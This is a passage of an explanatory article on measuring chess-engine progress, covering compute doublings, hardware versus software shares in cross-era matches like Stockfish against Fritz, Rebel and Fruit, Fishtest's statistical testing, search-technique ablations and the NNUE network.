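Leaving out draws can overstate the value of a doubling, though. A faster computer brings fewer extra wins when two-thirds of the games are drawn, even if wins still outnumber losses by almost four to one. The ordinary Elo gain correctly measures the extra points scored, but it is a poor measure of how much the moves have improved.

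H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, suggested in the same thread that lopsided openings would avoid the problem. Stockfish's developers have since compared such openings with fairly balanced ones. In their tests, Stockfish 17 always had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, while the older Stockfish 14 had the same time, then four times and eight times as much.

The games were also scored in pairs, with the engines swapping colors between games. This score compares how many pairs each engine wins and ignores tied pairs, so frequent draws affect it less. The table, calculated from the results in *Useful data*, shows how much each doubling helped Stockfish 14. The pair score has its own units, so its figures should be compared only with each other.

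| Measure and openings | First two doublings, average | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced | 26 | 12 |
| Elo, lopsided | 38 | 42 |
| Pair score, balanced | 52 | 53 |
| Pair score, lopsided | 61 | 48 |

At these speeds, whether returns diminish depends largely on the openings and the measure. In games from balanced openings, the third doubling added less than half as much Elo as each of the first two, but it added just as much by the pair score. In games from lopsided openings, it added 42 Elo. The claim by Uri Blass, a longtime participant in computer-chess forums, that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed (*I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, 2026) is nearly right for long games from balanced openings, but the pair scores show that the extra time still improves the engine's play.

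The measured gain also depends on the choice of opponents. Blass had earlier objected to Laskos's adding up gains from matches between neighboring time settings. He guessed that a direct match between distant settings would show a smaller gap, while Laskos expected the opposite, if anything. The Stockfish 9 results on rebel13.nl support Blass. Three successive doublings, starting from 40 moves in 15 seconds, added 109, 94 and 83 Elo, or 286 in total. In a direct match, eight times as much time added only 253. Long chains of self-play matches may therefore overstate the total effect of hardware, even though draws make the later steps look small.

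### What fixed software leaves out

These experiments change the amount of search but usually keep the memory the same. Heinz, for example, gave every copy of Fritz a 32-megabyte table for storing positions, because a larger table would have been a second advantage. Real computers gained memory as they got faster, and longer searches need more memory. According to *Useful data*, cutting Stockfish 15.1's table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by 48 Elo in games with 60 seconds per side and by 94 Elo in games four times as long. Tests with a small fixed table can therefore understate how much a new computer adds to playing strength.

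The results also apply only to the program tested. In 2018 rebel13.nl compared CEGT ratings at 40 moves in 4 minutes with ratings at 40 moves in 20 minutes. When every program had five times as long, Alfil 15.4 gained 122 points relative to the field and Shredder 13 lost 31. Alfil's gain was the largest shown and was probably inflated by luck, but some programs clearly make better use of extra time than others.

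An estimate of hardware's share of progress can depend heavily on the assumed gain per doubling of computing power. In a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, hippke, who ran the experiment that slowed down Stockfish 8, attributed 700 Elo of about eight years' progress to software and 375 to hardware. The estimate was based on 70 Elo per doubling and a 400-fold increase in computing power, but that increase is 8.6 doublings, which at 70 Elo each would add about 605 Elo. With software still at 700 Elo, hardware's share would be 46 percent. At 30 Elo per doubling, the figure hippke gives for the fastest settings, hardware would have added about 260 Elo, or 27 percent.

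In the post itself, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists software that is better adapted to bigger computers, alongside better software and bigger computers. No self-play experiment can measure the effect of this adaptation. Speeding up Belle shows how much better the same program would have played on a faster machine, but not what program Thompson and Condon would have written for that machine.

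## Playing new engines on old hardware and old engines on new hardware

Matches between engines of different eras can show how much newer programming improves play at a given hardware speed. Testers seldom need the original computers, since a time limit or a cap on nodes per move can simulate old hardware.

### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment. In the first match, the old engine runs on a typical computer of its time, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on a typical computer of its time, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to catch up.

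Both results are compute-equivalent gains, but at different levels of play. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old computer's compute to match the old engine, a gain of 100, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's compute to match the new engine. The first figure measures how much programmers have improved at the task the old engine was built for. It may understate what they could achieve, because few people still write engines for slow machines. The second figure also includes gains from adapting engines to bigger computers.

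Christiano suggested Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, as the old engine and a recent Stockfish as the new one. On the old computer, both engines would be limited to the memory of the time. They would go without opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluation rules if producing these took more computation than the old programmers had available. A third engine would serve as a check, since a direct match between two engines can mislead.

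The new engine on the old computer could be whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny machine, not necessarily Stockfish. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop Komodo, wrote in the forum thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020) that Komodo is much stronger than Stockfish in very shallow searches, because Stockfish prunes even its main lines heavily. Tests that slow Stockfish down may therefore underrate modern software on the slowest computers.

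### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

The programmer known as hippke had already run part of the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke tried to measure how much more the computers of the past could have done with better algorithms, a situation called a hardware overhang. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, played thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older engines. hippke then matched each speed to a year using MIPS, a measure of processor speed in millions of instructions per second.

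Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's in 1997, when it was limited to 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 runs at 70 MIPS. By this estimate, modern software would have let an ordinary desktop computer match the world champion three years before Deep Blue did with 30 processors and 480 chess chips. hippke put the overhang at no more than a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. It was smaller on the 386 computers of around 1990, which were too slow for any program to search much.

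MIPS ratings overstate how fast old computers run Stockfish compared with new ones, though. According to hippke's figures in the comments on the post, a Pentium 150 searches about 20 nodes per second for each MIPS, less than half the roughly 47 that a modern Ryzen searches.

For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the experiment with measured node speeds. CCRL rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on an Athlon processor with 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds per move. At 777,000 nodes per second, that is 17.5 million nodes per move. hippke then matched each copy of the engine against another with half as much time, and subtracted each drop in rating from 3302 in turn.

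| Nodes per move | Rating | Loss from halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

This time hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. PC engines actually reached that level in about 2006, so the gap was again roughly ten years.

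The date of 1997 does not follow from these numbers. On this ladder, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes per move for a rating of 2850. hippke lists 6,200 nodes per second for a Pentium 75 from 1995, which would search that many nodes in 13 seconds. hippke probably confused nodes per move with nodes per second. He assumed speeds of 200,000 nodes per second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022, and steady growth between the two implies about 86,000 per second in 1997, which is close to the number of nodes the engine needs for a whole move.

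The ladder has its own problem, which pushes the date the other way. Its losses at the top are much smaller than other testers have found. Stockfish 8 lost only 97 points over four halvings, from 17.5 million nodes to 1.1 million, while Houdini 3 lost about 320 over nearly the same range in Laskos's experiment. Feh, who started the 2020 thread, found that a later Stockfish gained 180 points when its nodes rose from 130,000 to 260,000, while hippke's figure for a similar step is 53. The first step on the ladder rests on only 100 games, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

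If Stockfish 8 lost points at Houdini's rate, it would need about half a million nodes per move to reach 2850. A Pentium 75 could still search that many in 80 seconds, well within the three minutes per move of a classical tournament game. At 22.5 seconds per move, the engine would need a computer about three and a half times faster, from the later 1990s. An overhang of about ten years is therefore still a reasonable rough estimate, although hippke's derivation of it is flawed.

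### How strong that is against humans

An engine rated 2850 by playing other engines would not necessarily match Kasparov. In the 2020 thread, Kaufman described a four-game match in which Komodo beat the grandmaster Sergei Erenburg 3.5 to 0.5. Komodo ran on one core of a laptop with a thirtieth of Erenburg's time. These conditions were equivalent to searching about 60,000 nodes per second with equal time.

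Kaufman estimated from this that Stockfish 11 would need perhaps 5,000 nodes per second to play like a human rated 2600. Laskos thought the same speed would give at least 2700, and warned that rating gaps measured between engines can be almost twice as large as those measured against top grandmasters. Hyatt, the author of Crafty, objected that many programs of the 1970s and 1980s had searched 5,000 nodes per second and none had become a grandmaster.

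Those programs searched far less selectively than Stockfish does, so Hyatt's comparison is weak evidence. A 1995 home computer running 2020 software could probably have played at grandmaster level, but it is much less clear whether it could have beaten Kasparov. Forum members have timed Stockfish on a real 486 and Pentium 75, and one of them, in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2020), guessed that Stockfish 11 would be rated 2900 to 2950 on the Pentium. That estimate is based on the machine's speed, not on games against humans.

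In the 2020 experiment, hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, while a typical 486 had 4 to 8 MB. But a search of 83,000 nodes can fill only a small table of positions, and hippke estimated that the extra memory shifted the result by less than a year. Old processors lack some instructions that Stockfish uses, so hippke had to rely on versions recompiled for them. Adapting Stockfish properly to such a machine might make it a few times faster, which would enlarge the overhang.

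Engines with neural networks do worse on old computers than engines without them. hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero would reach about 3000 on a Pentium 200, but Stockfish 8 needed only half as much computation for the same rating. Even the small network in later versions of Stockfish might not fit in a 486's memory. Some of the software progress since 2018 may therefore have been unusable on a 1994 computer.

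### Rebel 6 on a modern computer

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran the opposite match. Pre-2001 versions of Fritz could not connect to modern testing software, so hippke used Rebel 6, a mid-1990s version of the program that won the world computer championship in 1992. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against it.

Such a one-sided score gives only a minimum for the rating gap, so hippke later rented faster computers and played 1,911 games between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18, all as White, and lost the rest. hippke calculated a gap of 941 Elo, with a margin of error of 63.

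Stockfish 13 had a CCRL rating of about 3630 at this speed, which put Rebel 6 at 2689 on a modern computer. SSDF had rated Rebel 6 at 2415 on a Pentium 90. hippke credited this 274-point difference to hardware and the 941-point gap between the two engines on modern hardware to software. Hardware therefore accounted for 23 percent of the 1,215 points between Rebel 6 on the Pentium 90 and Stockfish 13 on a modern computer.

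The 274 points are much less certain than the 941, because hippke subtracted an SSDF rating from one based on CCRL's scale. SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points in 2000, and with the lowered rating, hardware would have added 374 points out of 1,315, or 28 percent. The 274 points also look low for a computer about 200 times faster, since they work out to 36 Elo per doubling of speed, less than half of what Thompson measured for Belle.

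Hardware's share also depends on which engine gets the faster computer. Rebel gained 274 points from it, but Stockfish 8 would lose about 430 points from a 200-fold slowdown on hippke's ladder, and nearly 800 at Houdini's rate. If Stockfish 13 would lose as much, hardware would account for 35 to 66 percent of the same 1,215 points. Christiano's two matches were meant to show this difference. The newer engine makes better use of a fast computer, so its lead over the old one is larger on a fast computer than on a slow one.

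Adjusting the thinking time until two engines are equal avoids the problem of joining rating scales. In a rough test, hippke found that Rebel 6 with 16 million nodes per move was about as strong as Stockfish 13 with 20,000. On hippke's laptop, Rebel took 21 seconds per move and Stockfish about a fortieth of a second. The compute-equivalent gain at that level of play is therefore about 800-fold.

Even older programs now run on modern computers. Pedro Mendes, in *PDP-11 Chess VI (Belle) By Ken Thompson (1973) ported* (2026), reported results from a blitz competition among 59 engines, with Stockfish 17.1 fixed at a rating of 3780. Thompson's 1973 program, an ancestor of Belle, was rated 1807, and a port of the Soviet program Kaissa was rated 2112. Even on hardware about half a century newer, they were roughly 1,700 to 2,000 points behind Stockfish.

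Such tests can go wrong if an emulator copies the old computer's speed along with its program. A participant in *When PC double speed how do we calculate the Elo Gained?* (2021) expected an old Mephisto program to play at about 2400 on a modern PC and was puzzled that it was rated only 1570. The program was apparently running no faster than it had in the 1980s.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

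The gap is easier to measure over a shorter period. hippke compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021) and chose a good desktop processor from each year. Stockfish searched 10 million nodes per second on the older processor and 78 million on the newer one, so hippke counted the hardware gain as eightfold.

Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 13 (uncertainty range 30 to 35). With eight times as much thinking time, it made up 189 Elo. The full gap between the two versions was 379 Elo on CCRL's list, or 631 in the Stockfish developers' matches between versions. Dividing 189 by each gap, hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress, and software the rest.

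That calculation uses the wrong total. CCRL tests both versions with equal computation, so the 379 points measure software alone. The total gain from the old engine on the old processor to the new engine on the new one is 379 + 189, or 568 points. Hardware accounts for 189 of those, about a third. If the software gain is instead the 631-point self-play gap, the total is 820 points and hardware's share is 23 percent.

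Counting in doublings gives a similar answer without using ratings. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of 8, or three doublings, so hardware accounted for three of the eight doublings, or 38 percent.

Even this result may overstate the contribution of hardware. The newer processor has 16 cores and the older one 4, so much of the eightfold gain in speed comes from extra cores. hippke simulated this gain by giving the engine eight times as much thinking time, which usually helps an engine more than spreading the search over extra cores. The games were also short, at 30 seconds or less. hippke expected the result to hold for longer games but did not test it. A check at 10 million nodes per move gave a factor of about 27, but it used only ten games.

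Counting extra cores can change the estimated hardware gain by almost a factor of ten. In the forum thread *harware vs software advances* (2010), Hyatt and Don Dailey, Komodo's original author, disagreed about how much faster computers had become since 1995. Dailey compared single cores using the speed of an old version of Rebel and got a factor of about 100. Hyatt put it close to 1,000, because Crafty had gone from 30,000 nodes per second on a Pentium to about 27 million on a machine with eight cores. Dividing Crafty's speedup by eight gives about 110 per core, so the two nearly agreed on the gain per core.

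### Fritz at the strength of 1995 and of 2015

hippke later produced graphs for the comparison Christiano had wanted most, between the Fritz of 1995 and a modern engine. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 as the modern engine because later versions contain networks that take a great deal of computation to train, and the aim was to count only the computation used during play.

Christiano estimated from the graphs that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. A team with modern hardware and the old software could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computing. Christiano concluded that software progress had been several times less important than hardware progress at that level of play, even though investment in software had grown much faster. Software contributed about 5.6 doublings and hardware at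 least 10, so software's share was no more than 36 percent.

Software looks far more important when the standard is the strength of 2015, because Fritz gains so little from each further doubling that no practical amount of hardware would bring it up to that level. The same curves support both readings, depending on whether the chosen standard is one that old programs could reach.

Christiano considered the factor of 50 more relevant to the question of how far ahead a project would be if it suddenly had 20 years of software progress that its rivals lacked. Christiano added that the saving would have been much larger against Deep Blue, because it used far more computation than the Fritz team did.

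### Larger time odds

Some testers have given the older engine a large speed advantage to see whether it could then beat the newer one. Albert Silver, an editor at ChessBase, heard a grandmaster claim that ten years of engine progress had come entirely from hardware. In response, he ran the latest Komodo on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine from 2006, on a four-core desktop computer (Silver 2014, *Komodo 8*). Komodo took about 50 times longer to search 20 plies on the phone than on the desktop.

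The phone won 5 to 1, with four wins and two draws. There were only six games because Silver had to enter every move by hand. ChessBase had a commercial interest in the result because it sold Komodo. Some readers objected that software from 2006 could not make full use of a processor from 2014. The match refutes the claim that software had stood still, but it is too short to show how much more than 50 times the speed Shredder would have needed to match Komodo.

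Stockfish has also won longer matches with far less thinking time than its opponent. In Feh's test, Stockfish 11 searched 120,000 nodes per move, while Gaviota 1.0, an engine with a CCRL rating of 2861, had about 150 times as much thinking time. Stockfish scored 54.5 percent over 200 games. Later in the same thread, Roman Zhukov played an April 2020 version of Stockfish against Fruit 2.1, one of the strongest engines of 2005. Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds per move, about 1,000 times as much as Stockfish, which had 8 seconds plus 0.04 seconds per move. Stockfish won 52 games, lost 11 and drew 37.

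Fruit searched an average of 275 million nodes per move, and Stockfish searched 187,000. Over three minutes, Stockfish's total works out to about 1,000 nodes per second, the speed hippke lists for a 386 from 1989. Fruit ran on a desktop processor about two decades newer than the 386.

| Older engine | Newer engine | Thinking by the older engine | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz, 1995 | Stockfish 8, 2016 | As in the 1995 championship | About 50 |
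| Stockfish 3, 2013 | Stockfish 13, 2021 | Games of 30 seconds or less | 30 to 35 |
| Rebel 6, mid-1990s | Stockfish 13, 2021 | 16 million nodes per move | About 800 |
| Fruit 2.1, 2005 | Stockfish, April 2020 | 275 million nodes per move | More than 1,000 |

The gain depends at least as much on the old engine's speed as on the years between the engines. Fifteen years of progress were worth a factor of more than 1,000 in computation against Fruit, while 21 years were worth a factor of only about 50 against Fritz. At 275 million nodes per move, Fruit was deep into diminishing returns, so Stockfish could save a great deal of computation by being slightly better. For the same reason, hippke's ten-year overhang applies only to Stockfish 8 at one level of play, and a later engine or a higher level gives a longer gap.

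### Software that needed better hardware

Zhukov's result came up again in *The future of computer chess* (2025), a forum thread about whether software had made any progress independent of hardware. Ronald de Man, a chess programmer, called the result proof of enormous progress. Christopher Whittington, who wrote engines in the 8-bit era, replied that most of the progress was possible only because computers gained memory and speed, and that a fair test would limit Stockfish to 64 KB.

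Memory during play cannot explain Stockfish's win over Fruit, because Stockfish had an 8 MB table and Fruit had 256 MB. De Man also pointed out that a home computer of 2005 could have 2 GB. Whittington's argument is stronger when applied to the computation used to develop Stockfish. John Kominek noted later in the thread that Stockfish's developers use what is effectively a supercomputer cluster to build an engine for desktops and phones. In a match with time odds, the benefit of that cluster appears as software progress.

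Kominek also repeated the slowdown experiment with five versions of Stockfish, from 1.31 to 16. All the games started from shuffled positions, and each engine had a fixed number of nodes per move. Where extra nodes helped most, doubling them added 100 Elo to Stockfish 1.31, 150 to version 5, 229 to version 11 and 319 to version 16. The newest version gained its 319 points at very low node counts, so modern engines reach a high level with very little searching.

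To compare hardware with software, Kominek assumed that computers double in speed every two years. Twenty years would then bring ten doublings, which would have added less than 1,000 Elo to Stockfish 1.31. Kominek judged the gap between versions 1.31 and 16, when both searched 65,536 nodes, to be much greater than the gain from speed. The test slightly favors the newer versions because the work done at each node has changed by a factor of about two. It also doesn't measure how well an engine divides its time between moves. Feh guessed that fixed node limits weaken Stockfish by nearly 100 Elo in fast games.

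### Machines with a few kilobytes of memory

Modern engines play well even on weak machines. In *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, forum user hammerklavier describes slowing an old Pentium to the level of a 66 MHz 486 by switching off its cache. Stockfish 7 then searched 6,000 nodes per second. With 30 seconds per move, it won every game against the 1990s program Genius running on an Android device, although hammerklavier did not say how many games were played.

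The evidence does not extend to the 8-bit chess computers of the 1980s and early 1990s. Thorsten Czub, who started the 2025 argument, challenged programmers to beat one of them, the Mephisto Nigel Short, which had a 5 MHz processor, 64 KB of program storage and 8 KB of working memory, and which SSDF rated at 1950. He argued that if software had really progressed, a modern programmer should be able to write a stronger engine for the same machine.

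De Man thought this would be easy because a programmer could take the best engine of the time and tune all its settings by computer. Srdja Matovic, another programmer in the thread, agreed that the result would be stronger but pointed out that the tuning requires modern hardware. Matovic had tried writing an engine for such a processor in C, but it ran very slowly. Whittington had doubts but would still have bet on a version of Stockfish cut down to 64 KB.

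The nearest thing to a test is Phoenix Chess, which a hobbyist wrote between 2015 and 2024 for a different machine, the TI-99/4A. This home computer from around 1980 had only one professional chess program, Video Chess. Phoenix Chess fits in 32 KB and represents the board with bitboards. It consistently beats Video Chess at that program's highest level, but is so slow that it is almost unplayable without an emulator that speeds up the machine. The hobbyist wrote it in a form of Pascal that runs much more slowly than the machine code professionals used at the time.

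## Measuring what single search and evaluation techniques add

Matches between programs from different eras show how much better the newer ones play, but not which changes made them better. To measure one technique, developers run thousands of games on equal hardware between two copies of an engine that differ only in that technique. They either add a new technique to one copy or switch off an existing one. Switching one off to see how much strength the engine loses is called an ablation.

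Even 20,000 games leave an uncertainty of 2 or 3 Elo, and many changes to a modern engine add less than that. The Stockfish project therefore tests changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fishtest uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 ideas a year. Like CCRL, Fishtest adjusts the time limit to each computer's speed.

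### How Fishtest decides

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which stops once the results favor one of two hypotheses strongly enough, so it usually needs fewer games than a fixed-length test when a change is clearly good or clearly bad. In the usual short test, each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the hypotheses are that the change is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points. The software calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if the change were worth 2 points than if it were worth nothing. The change passes if this ratio reaches 19 and fails if it drops to 1/19, which keeps the chance of either kind of error to about 5 percent. The software works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, so the limits are 2.94 and −2.94.

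*Dev Builds » 20241222-1426* (Xu, 2024) gives the full results for one small change to Stockfish's search. The short test stopped after 109,216 games, with 28,415 wins, 27,989 losses and 52,812 draws. Fishtest counts the points from each pair of games, with colors swapped between the two.

| Points from the pair | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 310 | 12,848 | 27,911 | 13,184 | 355 |

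The new version averaged 1.0039 points per pair, with a standard deviation of 0.3624. Dividing its lead of 0.0039 by the standard deviation gives t = 0.010763. Fishtest states its hypotheses on a scale called normalized Elo, which is based on the same ratio. On that scale, a change worth nothing has t₀ = 0 and a change worth 2 points has t₁ = 0.008141. For n pairs and small differences, the log-likelihood ratio is approximately

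n × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

Here the ratio is 54,608 × 0.008141 × (0.010763 − 0.004070), or about 2.98, just over the limit. The ratio rises only when the measured t is above the midpoint between the two hypotheses. It changes faster the farther t is from that midpoint, so large gains and losses end a test early.

A change must also pass a test in longer games, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, because some changes help only in fast games. Xu's change passed this test after another 66,918 games. In ordinary Elo, the version with the change led by 1.4 points in the shorter games and 2.0 in the longer ones.

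A worthless change has about a 5 percent chance of passing the short test and at most the same chance of passing the long one, so at most about 25 of 10,000 worthless changes would get into the engine by luck. A greater problem is that stopping a test when the results look good tends to overstate the gain, so adding up the gains from successful tests would exaggerate progress. The developers check their total progress with separate matches of fixed length, which had 40,000 games in August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

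Changes that simplify the code need only pass tests showing that they do no harm. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641*, removed a change that had passed the long test for harmlessness but not the short one, and noted that it should have been required to show a gain in any case.

### What Stockfish loses without each technique

Stockfish's developers occasionally switch off parts of the search one at a time and record the estimated Elo loss in code comments. The update by bmc4 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247*, used 20,000 games for each part, at 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, with a margin of error of 1.8 Elo. The table gives the main estimates in the code from around the time of Stockfish 15, in 2022.

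| Technique | What it does | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Late move reductions | Searches moves that come late in the order less deeply | 98 |
| Pruning at shallow depth | Skips unpromising moves near the end of a line | 98 |
| Singular extensions | Searches a move more deeply if all the alternatives are much worse | 58 |
| Futility pruning | Drops a position whose evaluation is already far above beta | 25 |
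| Null-move pruning | Drops a position if the side to move could pass and still score at least beta | 22 |
| ProbCut | Drops a position if a good capture scores far above beta in a shallower search | 4 |

Null-move pruning works because moving is nearly always better than passing. The engine lets the side to move pass and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the score is still at least beta, a real move should do at least as well, so the engine skips the rest of the search from the original position. With 12 plies left to search, Stockfish 15 searches only about 4 plies beyond the pass.

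The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) proposed that the engine should respond to a high score after a pass by continuing the search at reduced depth, instead of dropping the position at once. In the forum discussion *verified null move*, bob reported that the check added nothing or lost a couple of Elo, while BubbaTough, who had tried many variants, warned that results from one engine might not apply to another. Stockfish 15 makes a similar check only in deep searches, and it never tries a pass when the side to move has only a king and pawns.

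Late move reductions depend on good move ordering. The engine searches the first few moves normally and the later ones less deeply. If a later move scores above alpha in the reduced search, the engine searches it again at full depth, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* explains. More recent versions of Stockfish also adjust the depth of that second search based on the result of the first. If the engine ordered its moves at random, it would often reduce the best one and either miss it or have to search it twice.

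The estimate for late move reductions includes many later refinements. Stockfish reduces a move less if similar moves have done well elsewhere in the search, and this adjustment is worth about 30 of the 98 points. The value also depends on the version used for comparison. In the forum thread *Adjustable search pruning depending on time control*, a member of the Komodo team recalled that Stockfish had gained a lot when it began reducing moves more at greater depths. But its earlier reductions had been extremely cautious, and the Komodo team found no evidence that the same policy helped Komodo.

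Reductions and pruning have together made Stockfish's search much narrower. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 plies from the starting position. Stockfish 17 examines less at each ply, so this ratio overstates its gain in efficiency.

### Techniques that are hard to switch off

The transposition table, which stores results for positions the engine has already searched, has no simple Elo value. Shrinking it from 64 megabytes to 16 did not measurably weaken Stockfish 15.1 in one-minute games. A 1-megabyte table lowered the engine's rating by 48 Elo but still saved a good deal of repeated work, so removing the table altogether would presumably lower it further. The table also stores the best move found in each position, which the engine tries first when it returns there, so an engine without a table would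 also order its moves less well.

Engines improve their move ordering in other ways, such as trying captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones early and keeping scores for quiet moves that have worked well before. One hobby engine that had ordered moves by evaluation alone gained about 50 Elo from a set of such rules. Stockfish already has most of them, so further refinements add little. For example, using the change in evaluation after a move to help order quiet moves adds about 3 Elo.

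Quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is calm, is even harder to isolate because programmers design the evaluation to work with it. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, trained a small network for Chinese chess. They left out every position in which quiescence search changed the score by more than 0.6 of a pawn, because including unstable positions ruined the training. If a tester switched off quiescence search in an engine with such a network, the result would mostly measure how badly the network scores positions in the middle of an exchange, which its training left out.

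Automatic tuning sets the many numbers in these rules. Stockfish 15, for example, divides a move's past record by 15,914 to decide how much to change its reduction. Fishtest can tune several numbers at once by shifting them in opposite directions in two copies of the engine, then moving them toward the values that win more games. The ablations don't show the benefit of tuning separately because it is included in the value of each rule that uses the tuned numbers.

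### Why the values do not add up

The pruning rules for shallow depths show how much techniques can overlap. Stockfish has six of them, and their separate values in the code are about 9, 9, 7, 3, 2 and 0 Elo, or 30 in total. But switching off the whole group lowers the engine's rating by 98 Elo. When only one rule is missing, the others still skip most of the same moves, so removing it has little effect.

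The separate values are also less precise than they look. In *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820*, FauziAkram (2023) added estimates from 25,000 games per term, but used lopsided openings, while bmc4 had used a standard set. FauziAkram also rounded to the nearest non-negative integer, so a rule that slightly weakened the engine would be listed as 0.

A technique's value can change even if its own code stays the same. In *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, VandeVondele (2020) repeated ablations from a year and a half earlier and found that futility pruning had become much more valuable. Only the margins in its code had changed, and VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. By Stockfish 15, the value of futility pruning had fallen below its original level.

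| Technique | Mid-2018 | January 2020 | Around Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futility pruning | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Pruning at shallow depth | 170 | 200 | 98 |

Stockfish adopted its neural network between the last two measurements, which may explain part of the fall. A better evaluation compensates better for a weaker search, and stronger play also produces more draws, which narrow the rating differences.

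Endgame tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with a few pieces left, now add almost nothing to Stockfish's strength, because the engine plays those endings well enough without them. In 10-second games, tables for up to six pieces added 14 to 17 Elo to versions 6 to 11, but only 7 to version 12, the first with a neural network, and 3 to version 15. In 50,000 games with Stockfish 17.1, the copy using the tables finished 1.3 Elo ahead, which is within the margin of error.

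The gain from a technique can also depend on thinking time. VandeVondele found that the gain from futility pruning changed considerably with the time limit, while the gain from singular extensions hardly changed. The effect of the time limit also varies between whole versions. Going from Stockfish 8 to 9 added 58 Elo in 10-second games and 69 in one-minute games, while going from 9 to 10 added 71 and 66, respectively.

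The gain from newer software looks much larger at longer time limits when measured in computation, but smaller when measured in Elo. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match Stockfish 17 when the newer version has 10 seconds, and about 16 times as much when it has a minute. With equal time and balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead shrinks from 108 Elo at 10 seconds to 72 at a minute.

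### The neural network of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that programmers had written and tuned. Its replacement, a neural network called NNUE, came from shogi, where Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018. A neural network would normally be far too slow for an engine that scores millions of positions, but NNUE reuses most of its calculations from one position to the next.

The inputs to the network record which piece stands on which square. The first layer adds together columns of stored numbers, one column for each piece on the board. A quiet move only moves one piece to another square, so the engine can usually subtract one column and add another instead of adding them all again. The remaining layers are small and need little computation.

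When the developers switched off these partial updates in a 2023 version of Stockfish, its speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million nodes per second, and it lost 68 Elo in one-minute games. In effect, the updates gave the same benefit as a computer 1.85 times as fast. Even with them, Stockfish is slower than its last version without a network, which searched 2.3 million nodes per second on the same model of processor, so the network's scores have to be much better to make up for the lost search.

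Stockfish's developers added NNUE on August 6, 2020. The next release, version 12, was 174 to 217 Elo stronger than version 11 in five-second games, depending on the openings. It also contained ordinary patches, but version 11 had gained only 24 to 32 Elo over its predecessor under the same conditions, so NNUE probably accounts for most of the jump. Tan and Watkinson Medina report a gain of about 100 Elo from NNUE in their Chinese chess engine, though its old evaluation used only tables of piece values for each square.

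*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) plots how much less computing successive versions of Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 needed to play at the same level. The line rises steadily with small fluctuations, apart from the same clear jump in 2020.

Some of the gain came from adapting the search to the network. Two days after the switch, Vizvezdenec (2020) made the engine prune more, writing in *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635* that the search now seemed far from optimal, especially the parts that use the evaluation. Later that day, a change to late move reductions by Corzo (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200808-2042*, passed its short test after only 8,440 games, with a lead of about 6 Elo. New improvements were easy to find because the search had been tuned for the old evaluation formula.

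### Gains from one release to the next

*Useful data* includes a tournament among Stockfish versions 7 to 15, in which each engine had five seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move. The table shows how much each version gained over the one before.

| Stockfish version | Gain, standard openings | Gain, lopsided openings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87 | 96 |
| 9 | 40 | 47 |
| 10 | 56 | 57 |
| 11 | 24 | 32 |
| 12 (NNUE) | 174 | 174 |
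| 13 | 65 | 71 |
| 14 | 67 | 77 |
| 15 | 42 | 74 |
| Total | 555 | 628 |

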